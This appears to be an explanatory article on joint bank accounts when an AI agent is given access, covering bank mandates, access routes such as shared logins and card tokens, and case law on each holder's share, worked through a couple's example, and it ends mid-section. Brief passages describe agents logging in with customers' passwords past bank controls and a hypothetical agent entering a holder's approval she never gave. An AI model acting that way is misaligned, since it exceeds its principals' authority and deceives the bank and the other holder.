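# Joint bank accounts and shared payment credentials delegated to AI agents

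## Joint accounts and the ways an AI agent gets access to them

A joint bank account has two or more named holders. Couples use joint accounts for rent and groceries, flatmates use them for bills, and elderly parents open them with a grown child who helps with the paperwork. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as paying a bill or moving savings to an account that pays more interest. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that Meta's assistant Muse topped the app download charts in September 2026 and that OpenAI released its own agent, Dots, a few weeks later. In the second half of that year, some customers began giving such agents access to their money, including money in joint accounts.

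An AI agent with access to a joint account has at least two people to obey, and they may want different things.

### What the bank owes, and what the holders owe each other

A joint account involves two separate legal relations, and most confusion about joint accounts comes from running them together.

The first is between the bank and the holders. When people deposit money, it becomes the bank's, and the bank owes them that amount as a debt. On a joint account, the bank owes the debt to the holders together and, according to Bankrate, doesn't distinguish between their deposits. The account mandate, the holders' standing instruction to the bank, sets whose approval the bank needs for a payment. An either-to-sign mandate requires only one holder's instruction, while a both-to-sign mandate requires every holder's approval.

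Either-to-sign is the usual arrangement for households in the US. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's help page *A joint checking account owner took all the money out*, either person can in most circumstances withdraw the money and close the account. Citibank tells its customers much the same in *Joint Bank Accounts*, but adds that the bank may require all holders to act together if they dispute or give conflicting instructions. Each holder is also responsible for overdrafts, including those the other caused.

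The second relation is between the holders themselves. A holder's legal authority is what he or she may validly order the bank to do, regardless of who owns the money. A holder's share is the part of the balance that belongs to that person as against the other holder (lawyers call it a beneficial or equitable interest). A holder can therefore have authority to withdraw the whole balance but own none of it. Bankrate also writes that the money in a joint account belongs to both owners, which fairly describes the bank's view but leaves open how much belongs to each. The CFPB adds that state law may protect a holder who finds the account empty, which suggests that authority to withdraw money and ownership of it can differ.

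For example, Ana and Ben are a couple who live together and hold an either-to-sign account. Ana has paid in $9,000 and Ben $3,000. After $2,400 in rent on their shared home, $9,600 remains. The bank owes Ana and Ben $9,600, and it would owe them the same amount if Ben had paid in every dollar. Between Ana and Ben, however, who paid in the money and what it was spent on may matter a great deal.

### Holders, card users and delegates

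Banks give several kinds of people access to an account, but only some of them are holders. Ana and Ben are both holders. The bank owes them the balance, and each of them can order payments from the account.

An authorised card user can spend on somebody else's card account without being responsible to the card company for the bill. American Express (2023) suggests adding a cardmember as an alternative to opening a joint account, and warns that the primary account holder stays legally responsible for the monthly payments. If Ana added her sister to her credit card, her sister could buy groceries with it but would have no claim to the money in Ana's bank account.

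A person with third-party access, typically a bookkeeper or a carer, carries out tasks on an account that belongs to others. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* uses the term "Delegate" for some of these people, namely representatives whom the customer appoints through the bank's own tools. Those tools let the customer limit what the delegate can see and do. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank's notice of its November 2026 changes, states that the customer is responsible for what happens through that access.

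An AI agent is closest to the bookkeeper, since it owns none of the balance and may act on the account only as a holder permits. But while a bank that offers delegate tools knows about the delegates who use them, it may not know about an agent, depending on how the agent gained access.

### Four routes to the money

For a joint account, it matters whether each route lets the bank tell the agent from a holder, and Ana from Ben.

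| Route | What the agent gets | Agent or holder? | Ana or Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | A holder's username and password | The login looks the same; the bank catches some agents by other signs | The bank sees whose login it was |
| Open banking consent | A permission that a holder grants through the bank | The bank sees an outside provider | The bank sees who gave the consent |
| Card token | A substitute card number | The issuer can tell, if it knows the token is for an agent | The issuer sees whose card it was, if the two cards have different numbers |
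| Wallet key | A secret key that signs cryptocurrency payments | No bank is involved; a copied key gives identical signatures | Visible only if each has a separate key |

Sharing a login is the crudest way to give an agent access. Ben types his online banking username and password into the assistant, and the assistant signs in as Ben. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had handed over their credentials. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, a legal briefing in National Law Review, describes the result as "indistinguishable from the customer" to the bank's systems. The agent has the customer's full permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate audit trail.

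Banks do catch some of these agents. The same briefing cites the chief executive of Charles Schwab, a US broker, as saying that his firm blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that it blocks Muse alone "dozens of times a week". Schwab presumably detects them by how they connect or click, since the password can't distinguish them from the customer. These counts leave out any agents Schwab didn't notice. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling one agent from another, and telling an agent that a customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

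If Ana and Ben have separate logins, the bank can see which one the agent used, but that may not show who gave the order. If Ana set up the household's agent with her own password, an order from Ben looks to the bank like an order from Ana.

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Schwab each said that they block outside agents from logging in as customers, and PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada does the same. Wells Fargo instead tells customers that it may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if the customer had made them, which could affect who pays for a mistake. It also keeps the right to block particular tools.

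With an open banking consent the agent need never learn the password. Ben tells the bank, on the bank's own page or app, that a named outside firm may use the account in certain ways, and the firm gets a connection of its own. (Not everything that goes by the name works like this. Mother Jones notes that many customers of Plaid, a US data-sharing service, give it their bank logins, while others connect through the bank's portal. For the purpose of telling people apart, the first group is back at the shared login.)

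In the US, the large banks that restricted agents' access in October kept these connections read-only. An agent can see a JPMorgan balance through Plaid but cannot send money or pay a bill. OpenAI says ChatGPT's finance feature also cannot move money, pay bills or change account settings. In a British pilot, however, the pizza chain Papa John's built an agent that takes an order and pays for it directly from the customer's bank account, using connections from Lloyds and the payments firm TrueLayer. According to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*, the customer sets spending limits once, for each merchant or for a period, and approves them in the banking app. The bank then declines any payment that exceeds those limits. The customer can cancel the arrangement at any time.

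A bank can distinguish these payments from those Ben makes himself because they arrive through the provider's connection. It also knows that Ben, not Ana, gave the consent. Once the connection is live, however, the bank cannot tell whether Ana or Ben told the agent to make a particular payment.

A card token is a substitute card number that works only for a given agent, device or merchant. Mastercard began offering a similar product in September 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, explains that the cardholder gives the agent a virtual card and can cap its spending, limit where it shops, or insist on approving each checkout. If the issuer knows that a number belongs to an agent, it can tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. The common rules for this are still in draft. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that maintains the EMV card specifications,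 published a framework for comment on 1 September. One of the main problems it addresses is how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent.

A plain card number that a customer pastes into a chat offers none of this and amounts to sharing a login. JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with its customers' card numbers, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Stripe, a payments company, gets agents' purchases through with a one-time virtual card instead. Merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

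A token can be traced to either Ana's or Ben's card if each card has its own number, but it may not be if both cards share a number. Even when the token identifies the cardholder, someone else may have asked for the purchase.

Households that keep cryptocurrency together can have the same dispute as joint bank account holders. A wallet pays when someone signs the payment with its private key, and the network checks only that the signature is valid. If an agent has a copy of the key, nobody can tell its signatures from Ana's or Ben's. Separate keys help. A multi-signature wallet pays only when a minimum number of its keys have signed, and in the common designs anyone who inspects a payment can see which keys signed it. Accounts at an exchange can work differently. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that Coinbase lets agents manage investment portfolios.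 Where the exchange keeps the keys, the customer's position is much more like that of a bank customer with a login.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which an agent acts as if it were the user, from delegation, in which it proves what the user has allowed and remains identifiable as separate from the user. Replacing a shared login with a consent or a token moves the agent from impersonation to delegation and gives the bank much more information about it. The change helps Ana and Ben much less. South notes that OAuth and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for granting access and confirming identity, were designed for individual users, and that as of October 2025 no popular protocol supported an agent shared by several people. So on the three routes that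 lead to a bank, the payment itself does not show which holder asked for it, and the agent has to keep track if anyone is to know.

### How far people let agents pay

By late 2026 many Americans used AI agents, but few let them pay unsupervised. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports an October survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm. The survey found that 68% used an agent at least once a week for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details and only 15% would share financial information with one. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports similar results from Visa's survey of 2,065 US consumers, in which 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

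Even fewer people are willing to let an agent buy on its own. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% are willing. Sataua cites 7% among US and British fashion shoppers, and Chain Store Age gives 9% from an Accenture survey. Gartner (2026), with a small sample of 322, found that willingness to let AI make the purchase decision peaked at 11%, for cheap things like household supplies.

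ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a result far out of line with the others, from a survey by the marketing firm Croud in which 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since respondents only had to be open to the idea for some purchase. It may not explain all of it, because Gartner also asked about low-stakes purchases. Most of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the answer, and they record what people say they would do. The customers who gave Muse their bank passwords may not have thought of that as letting an agent pay.

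### Ben's instruction

Ana and Ben have a household AI agent that they both give instructions to. Suppose it has a way to move money out of their joint account, though it is far from certain that an agent would have one at a large US bank in late 2026.

Ben tells the agent to send $6,000 from the joint account to his own. The account holds $9,600, so the transfer would leave $3,600. The $6,000 is twice the total Ben has paid in. Because the account is either-to-sign, Ben could make the transfer himself in the banking app without Ana's approval. But he has asked the agent, which also works for Ana, to do it. Should it send the money?

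## Finding out what each holder may order the bank to do

Ana and Ben's account mandate lets either of them order a transfer. Ben could therefore send the $6,000 himself, unless a written notice to the bank or a court order has since changed this. The bank's terms on third-party access determine whether software may send the order for him.

### Reading the account mandate

Holders agree to an account mandate when they open the account, but many would have trouble finding it later. For *Joint Bank Accounts: Who Needs Them?* (2026), the law professors Reid Weisbord and Stewart Sterk opened joint accounts at six banks in three US states. The banks had replaced the paper signature card, which used to record the contract, with prompts that customers clicked through on a screen. At some banks, the clerks gave customers no copy of what they had signed.

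Most of the prompts about withdrawals left out who would own the money. The paperwork is likely to be more reliable on who can withdraw it. The law protects a bank that pays an authorised person, and Weisbord and Sterk point out that this gives banks a strong reason to record who is authorised. Anyone setting up an agent should ask the bank for the current agreement and check how many approvals a payment needs, whether online transfers need the same number, and whether everyone named on the account is a holder. Tennessee, for example, requires banks to let customers name an "additional authorized signatory", which is a different status from joint owner.

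An agent shouldn't test Ben's authority by attempting the payment, because a bank that requires two approvals may still pay with only one by mistake. Cyprus Finance Corporation did this in a case that reached the English High Court in 1982.

Ana and Ben may also have private rules, such as asking each other before spending more than $500. These don't bind the bank unless it has agreed to them, and a bank may well refuse. Weisbord and Sterk cite *Bender v. Cleveland Trust Co.*, an Ohio case from 1931, in which an infirm customer wanted his wife to be able to withdraw money only on his behalf. The bank turned him down because it would have had to keep checking her withdrawals.

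### Why the bank can pay one holder and owe the other nothing

When a bank pays money it owes, the payment discharges the bank, meaning that it no longer owes that amount. The bank promised to pay either Ana or Ben, so if it pays Ben the $6,000, Ana can't demand that money from the bank, even if she can prove that most of it was hers.

In the US, much of this law comes from the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on estates and related matters that states can adopt in whole or in part. In Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *§6-222. Payment on multiple-party account* lets a bank pay one or more of the "parties" (the code's word for holders) on request. The Legislature's *MRS Title 18-C, §6-226. Discharge* frees the bank from all claims to that money if the payment follows the account's terms, "whether or not the payment is consistent with the beneficial ownership of the account".

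The discharge protects only the bank. New Mexico's version, in FindLaw's *New Mexico Statutes Chapter 45. Uniform Probate Code § 45-6-226. Discharge*, expressly leaves the holders free to dispute between themselves who owned the money, so Ana could sue Ben for it.

The result can be harsh, as in the 1934 Wisconsin case *Marshall & Ilsley Bank v. Voigt*. According to Weisbord and Sterk, while a man was in hospital, his wife searched their home for the passbook of their joint account and used it to withdraw everything shortly before he died. The court found that he had added her to the account only for convenience and had given her none of the money, but his estate still had no claim against the bank.

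The discharge protects the bank only if it followed the account's terms. If a Maine account requires both holders to sign and the bank pays on one holder's word, section 6-226 doesn't protect it. The wording varies by state. According to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 15-15-226 Discharge*, a payment in Colorado must accord with the "type of account", which could matter if the holders have added a special term.

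Public.Law's *Probate Code section 5401* requires a California bank to follow the account agreement if it calls for several signatures, although a sole survivor can still collect the money. The section does not require the bank to ask where a deposit came from or what a withdrawal is for in order to establish net contributions (what each holder has paid in, less what was taken out for that holder). The bank also does not have to limit withdrawals to a holder's contribution. If the agreement lets either holder sign, the bank therefore has no duty to stop Ben from withdrawing more than the $3,000 he paid in.

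### What a notice or court order changes

Under Colorado's section, the discharge doesn't protect the bank for payments it makes after a holder, such as Ana, tells it in writing to stop paying under the account's terms. A similar Arkansas rule for "agency accounts", in PocketLaw's *Section 23-47-307. Discharge*, applies once the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice.

A phone call has a weaker effect than written notice. In New Mexico, only written notice or formal service of court papers affects the bank's protection from liability for a payment. But if the bank has any reason to believe that the holders are in dispute, it may refuse to pay without being liable. So if Ana phones, the bank is not liable whether it stops Ben's transfer or lets it through. If she writes and the bank still pays Ben, it may also have to pay her if the money turns out to be hers.

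If Ana complains only to the household agent, the bank's position doesn't change, because a complaint to the agent isn't a complaint to the bank. Whether the agent should then pause is a separate question.

A court order can stop a holder from collecting money even when the account mandate still authorises him to do so. Cyprus Mail's *Banks are obliged to act on the terms agreed with clients* (2023) describes a couple whose bank could operate their joint account on either spouse's instructions. The trial court held that the bank had to accept the husband's instructions, and ordered it to pay him the amount it had moved from his own account into the joint one. The wife's claim that she had helped to earn the money was no defence, since only the Family Court could decide that. However, the Family Court had already prohibited the husband from collecting any of the balance.

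An agent may be unable to tell from the bank's app whether a court has restricted either holder. Whoever sets up the agent has to ask both holders, and ask again if they separate.

### A tax levy on three people's money

In *United States v. National Bank of Commerce* (1985), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether one holder's right to withdraw from a joint account let the government collect his tax debt from it when nobody knew who owned the money. The case concerned two accounts in Arkansas with a combined balance of $1,563.26, in the names of "Roy Reeves or Ruby Reeves or Neva R. Reeves". Neva was apparently Roy's wife and Ruby his mother. Any of the three could withdraw everything. Roy owed $856.61 in federal income tax, and the Internal Revenue Service served the bank with a levy, an order to hand over what the bank owed Roy. The bank refused because it didn't know how much of the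 money was his.

Two lower courts sided with the bank. The Court of Appeals held that the tax authority first had to prove the value of Roy's interest. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The tax statute covers "property and rights to property", and Roy had an absolute right under Arkansas law and his contract to make the bank pay him the full balance. The majority held that this right was a "right to property", so the government could use it as Roy could.

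The majority reasoned that even if Roy owned little or none of the money, a levy is provisional. It secures the money and leaves ownership to be decided later. Ruby and Neva could ask the tax authority to return their money or sue the government for it. The bank didn't risk paying twice, because under Arkansas law a payment to one holder was a complete defence against the others. The four dissenting judges in *United States v. National Bank of Commerce* (Cetient) objected that a holder may own none of the money he can withdraw, and that the ruling ignored the property of people who owed no tax.

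The majority called its holding narrow, and it doesn't extend to everyone with a claim against a holder. Under Arkansas law, an ordinary creditor of Roy's could not have used his right to withdraw. The decision clearly separates authority from ownership, since the levy succeeded even though nobody had established what Roy owned. But paying first and settling ownership later is much safer when the government holds the money. If Ben takes $6,000 and spends it, Ana may not get it back even if she wins in court.

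### The English position

English law reaches a similar result through the contract between the bank and its customers, which gives the bank a strict duty to carry out valid instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected a fraud victim's argument that her bank should have refused her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

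On an either-to-sign account, this can leave one holder responsible for the other's debts. Sandra Fielding's husband borrowed heavily on their joint account with the Royal Bank of Scotland. According to Law Gazette's *Banking law*, she said she had neither signed the account mandate nor known about the borrowing. The High Court still ordered her to pay £3,559,652.31 including interest, a figure given in a later judgment, The National Archives' *Dayman v Lawrence Graham (a firm)*. She lost her appeal in February 2004 and was bankrupt by July. According to the case summary *Sandra Estelle Fielding v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2004), this was because the mandate covered all borrowing on the account, without limit. There may be an exception if the bank had reason to suppose that her husband was abusing the mandate, but the source for this is a set of anonymous lecture slides on Prezi that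 quote the appeal judgment, so it needs checking against the judgment.

A both-to-sign mandate gives each holder much more protection. In *Catlin v Cyprus Finance Corpn (London) Ltd* (1983), reported by ICLR, the holders had told the bank to act only on instructions signed by both, but it debited the account on the instructions of one. The other sued, but the bank owed its debt to the holders jointly. If it also owed its duty to obtain two signatures only to them jointly, both might have to bring the claim, including the one who had given the instruction. A holder who had taken the money would be unlikely to join that claim, and the two-signature requirement would then protect nobody.

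Mr Justice Bingham avoided this by holding that the bank owed each holder a separate duty, according to the case note *Catlin v Cyprus Finance Corporation (London) Ltd* (1983). The innocent holder could sue alone. According to the slides on Prezi, the damages were her half-share of the money in the account, less her half of the £897.26 that remained. Her share therefore determined how much the bank had to pay her, but not whether it had broken its instructions.

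An earlier decision, *Brewer v Westminster Bank* (1952), reached the opposite result in a case where one holder had forged the other's signature. According to *Bank Pass Books and Statements*, two leading scholars doubted the decision, and the parties settled the appeal on terms very favourable to the innocent holder.

Even after Catlin, a bank that pays on one signature may have a defence if the payment settled a debt the customer owed. CMS's *Payment of a customer's debt without authority* traces this defence to the 1928 case *Liggett v Barclays Bank*. It might help a bank that let Ben pay the couple's rent without Ana's approval, but probably not one that let him transfer $6,000 to himself.

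### Whether one holder can appoint the agent

These rules predate AI agents, so we can only partly infer how they apply to one. On an either-to-sign account, Ben probably doesn't need to ask Ana before letting software send any order that he could send himself. A legal agent has to be a person or a firm, so an AI agent isn't one, and an instruction that it sends at Ben's request is better understood as Ben's own.

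Ben alone can't make the household agent an agent for the whole account. The Uniform Probate Code has a separate procedure for that, the agency designation, and the standard account form in *Bill No. 31-0226*, from the US Virgin Islands, provides for one. Under section 6-205 of the model code, all the parties must sign the designation, and it must name a person. An order the household agent passes on for Ben is still only Ben's order, even if both holders chose the agent.

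The bank may allow the agent to do less than the law permits. Some banks, for example, block agents' logins. The relevant account terms cover whether the bank lets software act on the account at all, whether one holder can grant access without the other, and whether the bank will treat the agent's requests as that holder's own.

A holder can't give an agent more authority than the holder has. The levy on the Reeves accounts worked the same way, since the government could demand the full balance only because Roy could. But an agent can easily have more access than authority. If the account were both-to-sign and the household agent had both logins, it could enter Ben's approval and then Ana's, and the bank would receive the two approvals it requires. If only Ben had asked for the payment, Ana's approval would be false, and Ben had no power to give it for her. The agent would need to get her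 consent to that payment or act within limits she had already approved.

Ana and Ben's account is either-to-sign, so that problem doesn't arise here. If Ana hasn't written to the bank and no court has restricted Ben, he has legal authority to order the $6,000 transfer. The agent can send that order for him if the bank's terms allow it. The bank may pay, and once it has, Ana can't recover the money from the bank. She may be able to recover some of it from Ben, and how much depends on their shares.

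## Calculating each holder's share of the money

How much Ana could recover from Ben depends mostly on where they live and whether they are married. Most US states base each holder's share on what that person put into the account. A minority start from equal shares, and English courts take a similar approach for spouses who pool their money. Ben's $6,000 transfer could therefore leave him owing Ana $4,200, $1,200 or nothing.

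### Net contributions

Weisbord and Sterk list 27 states and the District of Columbia that use net contributions, mostly in the words of section 6-211 of the Uniform Probate Code. Under that section, while all the holders are alive, the account belongs to them in proportion to their net contributions, unless there is "clear and convincing evidence of a different intent". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

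The Maine Revised Statutes' *Ownership during lifetime*, among other sources, defines each holder's share. The calculation starts with every deposit made by the holder or by someone else for the holder. It subtracts every payment to or for the holder, except money that went to another holder or to that other holder's use. It then subtracts a proportionate share of the bank's charges and adds a proportionate share of any interest.

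Under this definition, who benefited from a payment usually matters more than who ordered it. If Ana pays Ben's $600 dental bill from the account, Ben's net contribution falls by $600 and hers stays the same. Software that charged each payment to whoever approved it would wrongly deduct the $600 from Ana's contribution.

The definition has no formula for dividing rent on a shared home, which is partly for Ana and partly for Ben. An equal split seems natural if they use the home equally, but they may have agreed to split the rent 3:1, in proportion to their deposits.

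| | Rent split equally | Rent split 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's deposits less her part of the rent | $9,000 − $1,200 = $7,800 | $9,000 − $1,800 = $7,200 |
| Ben's deposits less his part of the rent | $3,000 − $1,200 = $1,800 | $3,000 − $600 = $2,400 |
| Ben's $6,000 transfer less his net contribution | $4,200 | $3,600 |

In both columns, the two net contributions add up to the $9,600 balance. If Ana and Ben split the rent equally and the bank then paid $48 in interest, $39 would belong to Ana and $9 to Ben.

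With rent split equally, the transfer reduces Ben's net contribution from $1,800 to minus $4,200. Ana's is still $7,800, but the account holds only $3,600. If Ben later pays in $4,200, his net contribution rises to zero and the account holds $7,800, all of which belongs to Ana.

A holder who claims more than this has to prove that the other holder meant to give it. In *McDaniels v. Rutter*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case that Weisbord and Sterk describe, Michael added his girlfriend, Heather, to his account, and her name stayed on it after they broke up. Nine years after the breakup, he deposited a $700,000 inheritance and then moved it to another account. Heather claimed half, arguing that the deposit had been a gift to them both. She lost because she couldn't prove that Michael had intended a gift.

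The Uniform Probate Code's drafters deliberately provided no default for unmarried holders when nobody can prove who paid in what. In their original 1969 comment, they predicted that a court would "undoubtedly" divide the money equally, but they dropped that comment when they revised the code in 1989. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 1624 (Gatto)* (2012), California law does provide a default. Without proof otherwise, it treats the contributions of everyone with a present right to withdraw as equal, whether or not they are married.

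### Equal halves

A minority of states treat a joint account as a joint tenancy, a form of shared ownership that judges developed for land. Most of these states presume that the holders own equal shares. New York is the best-known example, although its legislature has considered a bill to switch to net contributions. If the shares are equal, Ben owns $4,800 of the $9,600, and his transfer exceeds his share by $1,200.

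Courts in these states disagree about whether Ana could get the $1,200 back. In a 2021 Arkansas case, *Robbins v. Lemay*, a daughter emptied an account she held with her father, and the court let him sue for what she had taken beyond her half. In *Mack v. Mack* (2015), a Delaware court ruled against a mother whose daughter had withdrawn money the mother had deposited, holding that a joint tenancy allowed the daughter to do this. Weisbord and Sterk call this reasoning dubious because joint owners of land who part ways divide it, and neither can take it all. A court that followed *Mack* would find that Ben owed Ana nothing.

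Spouses can also have equal shares in a state that uses net contributions. Under the New Mexico Statutes' *Ownership during lifetime*, spouses' net contributions are presumed equal "in the absence of proof otherwise". If Ana and Ben were married and nobody proved that their contributions were unequal, each would have $4,800 and the excess would again be $1,200. But if Ana produced statements showing that she deposited $9,000 and Ben deposited $3,000, the shares would return to the figures in the table.

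In the nine US community property states, which include California and Texas, what either spouse earns during the marriage generally belongs to both equally. Six of the nine are also on Weisbord and Sterk's list of net-contribution states, so a married couple there has to consider both rules. If all $12,000 in deposits came from wages that Ana and Ben earned while married, each would own half of what remained, even if the statements showed who had deposited what. Savings from before the marriage, gifts to one spouse and inheritances usually remain that spouse's own. To calculate shares in these states, the agent would need to know where Ana got the $9,000.

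English law has a separate rule for married couples who pool their money. The law firm Birketts explains in *Joint bank accounts* that if both spouses pay in significant amounts, even unequal ones, and both draw on the account, courts presume that they own the money equally. The rule draws largely on *Jones v Maynard*, a 1951 dispute between former spouses who had both used a common pool of money for years. Mr Justice Vaisey declined to divide the pool in proportion to what each had put in. He applied the maxim that equality is equity, though only as a fall-back where no other basis of division was appropriate.

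If Ana and Ben are married, the common pool gives the same figures as the American presumption for spouses: $4,800 each and an excess of $1,200. But an English court would reach these figures even with records showing Ana's $9,000 in deposits, because people who pool their money have stopped tracking who contributed what. The result is much less certain if they are unmarried because, according to Birketts, English courts haven't decided whether the presumption of a common pool applies to unmarried couples.

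Something one holder buys with pooled money may belong to that holder alone. In *Re Bishop* (1965), an English court held that an investment bought in one spouse's name with money from the joint account is presumed to belong to that spouse. However, if the couple intended the account to fund joint investments, they own those investments together, whoever's name they are in. So if Ben used the $6,000 to buy shares in his own name, Ana would have to show that they had been saving to invest together to claim a share of them. If Ben only moved the cash to his own bank account, it would be harder to argue that he had bought something, though neither rule settles the question.

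### Ownership clauses in the account form

Holders can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on ownership when they open the account. Michigan has a statutory form on which they can choose whether the money belongs, during their lifetimes, to either holder alone, to both equally, or to both in another proportion that they write in. Few forms are this clear, as Weisbord and Sterk found when they opened their own accounts.

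Clear written terms can decide who owns the money in a joint account. In *Gibbons v. Gibbons* (Massachusetts, 1936), a husband opened an account with his wife on written terms that the money remained his and was not a gift to her. Five years later she took the passbooks and withdrew everything. The court sided with him because of those terms.

The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from the Bahamas, gave similar force to a bank's standard wording in *Whitlock and another v Moree* (2017). Francis Lennard had added his friend David Moree to his account in the Bahamas in 2009. According to *Did you mean to share your wealth*, an article by the law firm Withers, they signed the bank's ordinary application form and declared that they had read and understood its terms. Clause 20 made the money their joint property unless they agreed otherwise in writing. Lennard had supplied all of it, about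 $190,000 according to Stowe Family Law's *Privy Council dismisses Caribbean bank account dispute* (2018).

After Lennard died, the people claiming under his will argued that the money belonged to his estate. The Privy Council held, by three votes to two, that clause 20 determined who owned the money, and Moree kept it. If Ana and Ben had signed a similar clause and a court followed *Whitlock*, each would presumably own half of the balance while both were alive, regardless of the deposits and the rent.

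Other courts may not read a form this way. The bank's terms in *McDaniels* also provided that the holders owned the money "jointly, with right of survivorship", but Heather got none of it. The Pennsylvania court found nothing in those words about gifts during Michael's lifetime, so it went back to net contributions. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered *Whitlock* in 2025, in a dispute over a Dr Khoo's joint accounts. According to Legal Wires, a site that summarises cases, the court held that the bank's clauses did not settle who owned the balances, and relied instead on what Dr Khoo had intended when he created the accounts.

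*Whitlock* and *McDaniels* may differ because of the exact wording, or because Michael was still alive. Either way, an agent that read "jointly" in the bank's terms and concluded that Ana and Ben each owned half would often be wrong.

### One person's money in two names

Parents often add a grown child to an account without expecting the child to deposit money. Canadian courts apply the doctrine of resulting trust to these accounts. If someone puts property in another person's name and gets nothing in return, the court presumes that the recipient holds it for the giver. In *Pecore v Pecore* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that this presumption applies when a parent transfers money to an independent adult child. A child who claims the money was a gift must prove it on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence required by section 6-211.

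Suppose Ana were Ben's mother and had paid in the entire $9,600. A Canadian court would presume that Ben owned none of it, so the whole $6,000 would be excess. Evidence of what the parent intended can rebut that presumption. The daughter in *Pecore* kept the money because the evidence showed that her father had meant her to have what was left when he died.

The High Court of Australia's *Russell v Scott* (1936) had reached a similar result. An elderly woman opened a joint account with the nephew who handled her affairs. She made all the deposits and used the money only for her own needs, but the nephew was entitled to the balance when she died because she had intended him to have it. So a child or nephew can inherit the money in an account without having the right to spend it on himself while the depositor is alive.

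American courts often reach the same result by finding that the holders opened a "convenience account", from which the second holder may withdraw money only for the first. In *Estate of Nickles*, a 2016 Iowa case, an elderly woman had opened a joint account with her caregiver, who later claimed half of $250,000 that her conservator had withdrawn. The court rejected his claim, noting that he had never spent any of the money on himself or claimed it during her lifetime.

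### Recovering an excess withdrawal

Once Ben has the $6,000, Ana has to pursue him for it because the bank is discharged. She would usually sue for conversion, the civil wrong of treating somebody else's property as one's own. In *Estate of Haynes v. Gaines* (2023), an Ohio court held a woman liable for more than $83,000 she had wrongly withdrawn from an elderly couple's account. The couple had added her to the account so she could help with their finances and pay medical bills.

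Section 6-211 doesn't settle claims over withdrawals beyond a holder's share. Its official comment leaves them to the general law, although they are among the most common disputes between living holders. Weisbord and Sterk find this perplexing and ask what purpose the rule then serves. This gap was the central issue in the California Court of Appeal's *Lee v. Yang* (2003).

In June 1999 Holden Lee added his fiancée, Janet Yang, to three linked accounts at Bank of America, on terms that let either of them withdraw. She had already wired him $60,000, and her salary went into one of the accounts. She later made three withdrawals totalling $346,850.50, and they called off the wedding. Lee sued for the money. He said they had agreed that she would spend it only on things like household items and the wedding, and that they would consult each other before any large withdrawal. Yang said he had told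 her she could use all of it for any purpose. The trial court found that Lee hadn't proved the agreement.

Lee lost the appeal by two votes to one. California had adopted the net contribution rule, but the majority pointed out that it applied to "sums on deposit", and the money Yang had withdrawn was no longer on deposit. They decided who owned it by looking to a federal gift tax regulation that treats a withdrawal as the moment of the gift. They concluded that the excess became Yang's as a gift, whatever Lee had intended, unless some separate duty, such as an enforceable agreement, required her to account for it.

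Justice Rivera dissented. She argued that the right to withdraw protects the bank and does not make the person who withdraws the money its owner. The tax regulation sets when a gift happens but leaves whether there was one to state law. She would have required Yang to prove a gift. Rivera conceded that the majority's rule had "an elegant simplicity", since no one would have to trace deposits. But the net contribution rule has little effect if either holder can defeat it by withdrawing the money first.

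California's legislature eventually agreed with her. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's Law Revision Commission said in 2004 that the decision was wrong, and two bills to reverse it failed before a third came up in 2012. Section 5301 of the California Probate Code now defines an "excess withdrawal" as the amount by which a withdrawal exceeds the withdrawing holder's net contribution just before it. The other holders own that excess, unless there is clear and convincing evidence that they agreed otherwise.

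If Ana and Ben are unmarried Californians who split the rent equally, she could therefore claim $4,200. A court may reduce that to reflect money Ben withdrew and spent for her benefit. For example, if he used $700 of it to repair her car, the court could cut her claim to $3,500. Ana or someone acting for her has to bring the claim while she is alive, because her heirs can't bring it after her death.

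Proving the figures can be expensive, and on a $4,200 claim the expense could easily exceed the recovery. In *Estate of Cowling*, an Ohio case, a husband moved investments from accounts he held jointly with his wife to accounts that benefited his own children. After his death, her accounting expert testified that 74% of the assets in the children's accounts came from her contributions, and the jury put her loss at $255,354. Weisbord and Sterk doubt that she would have paid for the accounting if less money had been at stake.

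### What a transaction record leaves out

An AI agent with the full transaction history can do in seconds some of the work an accountant would charge for. The history shows dates, amounts and usually the name of whoever paid or received the money, but it leaves out much of what courts use to decide who owned the money.

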